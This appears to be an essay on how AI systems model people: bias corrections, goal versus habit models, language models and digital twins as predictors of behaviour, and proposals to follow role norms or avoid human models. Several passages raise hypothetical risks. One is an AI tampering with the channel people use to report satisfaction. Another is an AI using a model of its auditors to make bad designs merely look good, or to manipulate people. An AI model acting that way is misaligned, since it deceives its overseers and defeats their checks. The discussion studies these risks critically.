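Teo grants that δ exists by definition, because it is the gap between people and the agent model. The substantive claim is that δ changes with the situation in ways a researcher could predict. If so, a system that learns the pattern will predict people better than the agent model alone, at least in similar situations.

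The correction causes trouble when a system uses it to learn what people want. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse less than about 30% of the total. Suppose the total is £10 and accepting is worth

money received − 1.5 × shortfall from an equal share

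An offer of £3 is then worth 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0, so she refuses anything lower. A modeller can put the 1.5 × 2 term in the correction or in the reward function, and the predictions will be the same. But an assistant that bargains for her and treats the term as an error will accept £1.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers how to restrict such corrections. A list of known biases is only as good as current psychology, and a system that learns biases freely is subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The paper favours resource-rational models. These would count against a perfectly anti-rational planner, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. Refusing £1 saves no thought either, which suggests that the refusal reflects something she wants. However, Teo attributes all of δ to limited computation, and on that view the refusal looks more like a mistake,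 so people can still disagree about individual cases under a principled restriction.

### When to stop talking about goals

A system can also hold several descriptions of the same person, using goals by default and habits or cues when goals no longer predict what the person does. It then needs a rule for switching between them. One sensible trigger is unexpected behaviour, which Fisac and colleagues' drone already uses to lower its confidence. Another is a planned change to something the goal-based description leaves out, such as the wording of a reminder. This second trigger lets the system switch before it makes a bad prediction.

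If the report's deadline moves to Wednesday, the calendar assistant reasons from her goals and predicts that she will start sooner. If she deletes Tuesday's booking although nothing else has changed, it looks at her habits instead. Suppose she answers email from nine until lunch, and her only two early starts were on days when the email system was down. The assistant could suggest starting at eight, before the messages arrive. It would have to consider her goals again to judge whether she would welcome this, because a description of the cues she responds to doesn't include what is better or worse for her.

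The rule can fail. She may have deleted the booking because her son was ill, and an assistant that treats this as a habit will offer a remedy for a problem she doesn't have. jbkjr adds that a model of goals should match the real causes of behaviour as closely as possible if it is to keep working in new situations. This is a reason to model her at a lower level, where it is harder to identify anything as a want, as Steiner's thermostat argument showed. An assistant could also use knowledge of her cues to manipulate her.

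### Language models as models of people

A developer can instead use a language model to predict what someone will do. The developer doesn't have to specify a reward function or a planner, because the model has learnt from a vast amount of text by and about people.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested five language models on nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of what people would choose had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices had a correlation of 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but matched people even less well. (When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers came closer to what people had done.)

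The models were much better at interpreting choices. In another task, they were shown which sweets someone had picked and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Picking one sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than picking it when it is the only one on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Psychologists had already found that people interpret one another as almost perfectly rational, so the models seem to have learnt people's view of each other, including its errors.

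Later tests found similar problems in "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people using data about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins' answers were too well informed and contained too few mistakes. The twins strongly favoured the default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new experiment on the same tendency, which suggests that they were reproducing a published result. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), twins also behaved more like the rational chooser of economic theory than like people on tasks designed to expose biases. Using them to estimate someone's overall profile of answers was easier to defend, especially when the prompt contained plenty of relevant information.

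Studies of language models' own choices have more mixed results. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted separate values of β to gains and losses. People chose far more consistently between gains than between losses, but Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. A designer therefore can't make such models human-like just by adding noise.

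Language models can also err in the opposite direction, by departing further from rational self-interest than people do. Teo reviews 15 studies of language models in games, including one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. A rational, purely selfish player would never cooperate. This result counts against Teo's proposal that language models reproduce the rational baseline and leave out δ. Teo took many of the findings from abstracts, so the review does not reliably show how large such differences are.

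*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) links the excessive cooperation to preference training. It compares 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version its developer had trained further to give answers people approve of. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In the first round of bargaining, the further-trained versions won 61 to 32, but from the second round onwards the base models won 82 to 4. The further-trained versions also won on one-shot games, by 57 to 14, and on gambles, by 62 to 28.

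One proposed explanation is that people bluff and retaliate when they have a history with an opponent, and raters rarely approve of this. The formula for preference training shows how strongly that disapproval could affect a model. Suppose a base model gives retaliation a 30% chance and cooperation 70%, and the reward model scores retaliation 1 point lower. If the penalty for drifting from the base model has a weight of 0.5, the trained model gives retaliation a chance of about 5%.

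These counts show which version predicted better but not how accurate either was. All the models had publicly available weights, and the people were playing against language models, though many didn't know it. Still, the reversal between rounds makes it unlikely that further training simply made the models less capable.

The same errors can mislead developers who test an AI agent on simulated customers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers volunteered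 more information than the people did, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously. An agent tuned on such customers gets little practice with people who withhold information or lose patience.

On this evidence, a chatbot is better suited to modelling what people would endorse than to predicting what they will do. A developer who needs predictions should at least compare the chatbot with its base version, or train a model on recorded behaviour, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur.

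### Learning how people describe one another

Steiner proposes an "artificial intentional stance", in which an AI learns from people how to describe people in terms of beliefs and desires. *Humans interpreting humans* similarly proposes treating one person's judgement of another as evidence, but Steiner wants the AI to learn all the concepts people use in such descriptions. To understand that someone wants to eat a strawberry, for example, the AI needs the human concepts of wanting, eating and strawberries.

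Steiner argues that training such a model to predict as accurately as possible would defeat its purpose, because the most accurate description of a person may not include wants. Limiting the model's size wouldn't help much. People's psychological theories have changed over history, so there is more than one compact way to describe a person, and the AI could learn one that no human would recognise.

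He sketched a scheme in which an AI would translate between language and its own model of the world. A designer could then give it a description such as "human values are satisfied" and have it choose actions that make the description true. Rohin Shah liked the general idea of an AI that understands common sense and interprets instructions correctly, but objected that the scheme has no protection against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises it. An AI might learn a concept of satisfied values that fits every ordinary example, then find that the situation scoring highest on it is one that people would hate.

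Another reader worried that the AI would tamper with the channel people use to tell it they are satisfied. Steiner replied that an AI that had learnt how language matches the world would describe this as tampering with a channel, not as satisfying human values. But he accepted the broader point and concluded that the scheme puts too much strain on the concepts the AI has learnt.

Language models have since made part of this proposal look much easier. GPT-4o agreed with people about the sweets, which is a small example of an AI interpreting choices as people do. But the test involved no optimisation, so it doesn't address Shah's objection.

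### Is a wrong model a fault in itself?

Shah is less worried about wrong models in general. He expects every system to be misspecified somehow, and he wants to hear exactly how this will lead to bad behaviour before he treats it as a problem. He also thinks it shouldn't be very hard to do some good for something that is only roughly an agent. For example, people help trees by watering them without settling whether trees have goals.

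Shah does accept one specific harm, that a model with a fixed reward function handles changes in taste badly. If Alice likes sweet food in one decade and healthy food in the next, the system may learn a rule that depends on the date, which won't predict what she will like in the decade after. His critic in that discussion added that designers can revise their ideas about people whenever they like, but an AI can do so only if someone has built it to.

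Other researchers expect that a system will find the harm if it optimises strongly enough, whether or not anyone has described that harm beforehand. The optimiser's curse supports this view, as do Skalse and Abate's pairs of reward functions that agree in one setting and are opposed in another.

The more options a system searches, the less proof of harm should be required before rejecting its model of people. An assistant choosing among four free mornings has few chances to be misled by errors in its model, and its user will probably notice the serious mistakes, so it is reasonable to ask for a specific failure before rejecting the model. A system that compares millions of plans, many of which would put people in unfamiliar situations, is likely to choose a plan for which its model is wrong. Its designers may not be able to give an example of such a failure until one has happened.

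### Following the norms of a role

An AI system can rely less on an inexact model of a person if satisfying that person's preferences is not its target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean for a general assistant. It proposes that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and narrower systems should meet standards suited to their tasks. The people affected would negotiate these standards. The paper also argues that learning reward functions can still be useful in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

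A good human assistant would keep Tuesday morning free because the user asked for it, and would check with her before scheduling anything else then. The assistant can do this without deciding whether she really prefers to work at night. These norms of good assistance are less helpful when she deletes the booking for the ninth time. A good assistant might mention it or might leave her alone, and the choice depends on how she is likely to react and what she would want.

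Asking everyone affected to negotiate every such case would also be impractical. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore suggests that AI systems use less demanding approximations to what people would agree to after fair deliberation, chosen to suit the time and computing power available. Like people's rules of thumb, an approximation that works in ordinary cases may fail in an unusual one.

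### Leaving people out

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant go further in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), arguing that researchers should put more effort into making advanced AI safe without models of people. One of their reasons is that such models make the AI's work harder to check. They give the example of an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. If the AI knows nothing about its human auditors, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but an AI with a model of the auditors may have found a design that merely looks good.

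For example, suppose 80% of the AI's designs are good and the auditors always approve those (the numbers are invented). If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 98% chance of being good. If the AI can make 90% of its bad designs look convincing, that chance falls to 82%, barely above the 80% the city would have estimated without an audit.

They also worry about bugs. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, an AI that only solves puzzles will solve them badly, but an AI with an accurate model of human preferences may pursue what people most want to avoid. A good model of people would also help an AI manipulate them, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

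Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that if an AI has no model of people, someone has to turn each useful task into an exact specification, and such specifications usually leave out something that matters. An AI that only proves theorems doesn't obviously make the future better. Even the transport problem is hard to state without describing passengers, and puzzles can reveal something about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be more likely to develop models of people than one trained in computer-generated worlds, so today's language models are an unpromising starting point for their approach.

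In a later discussion with Garrabrant, Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he doubted there was a realistic path to success with very little modelling of people, and he wanted more work on human oversight, which itself gives an AI information about its overseers. Garrabrant replied that avoiding human models deserved effort partly because few people were working on it.

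A calendar program could work only with durations, deadlines and free slots, listing every timetable that fits and letting the user choose. Without a model of her preferences, it couldn't manipulate her, but it would also keep offering her Tuesday mornings even if she always rejected them.
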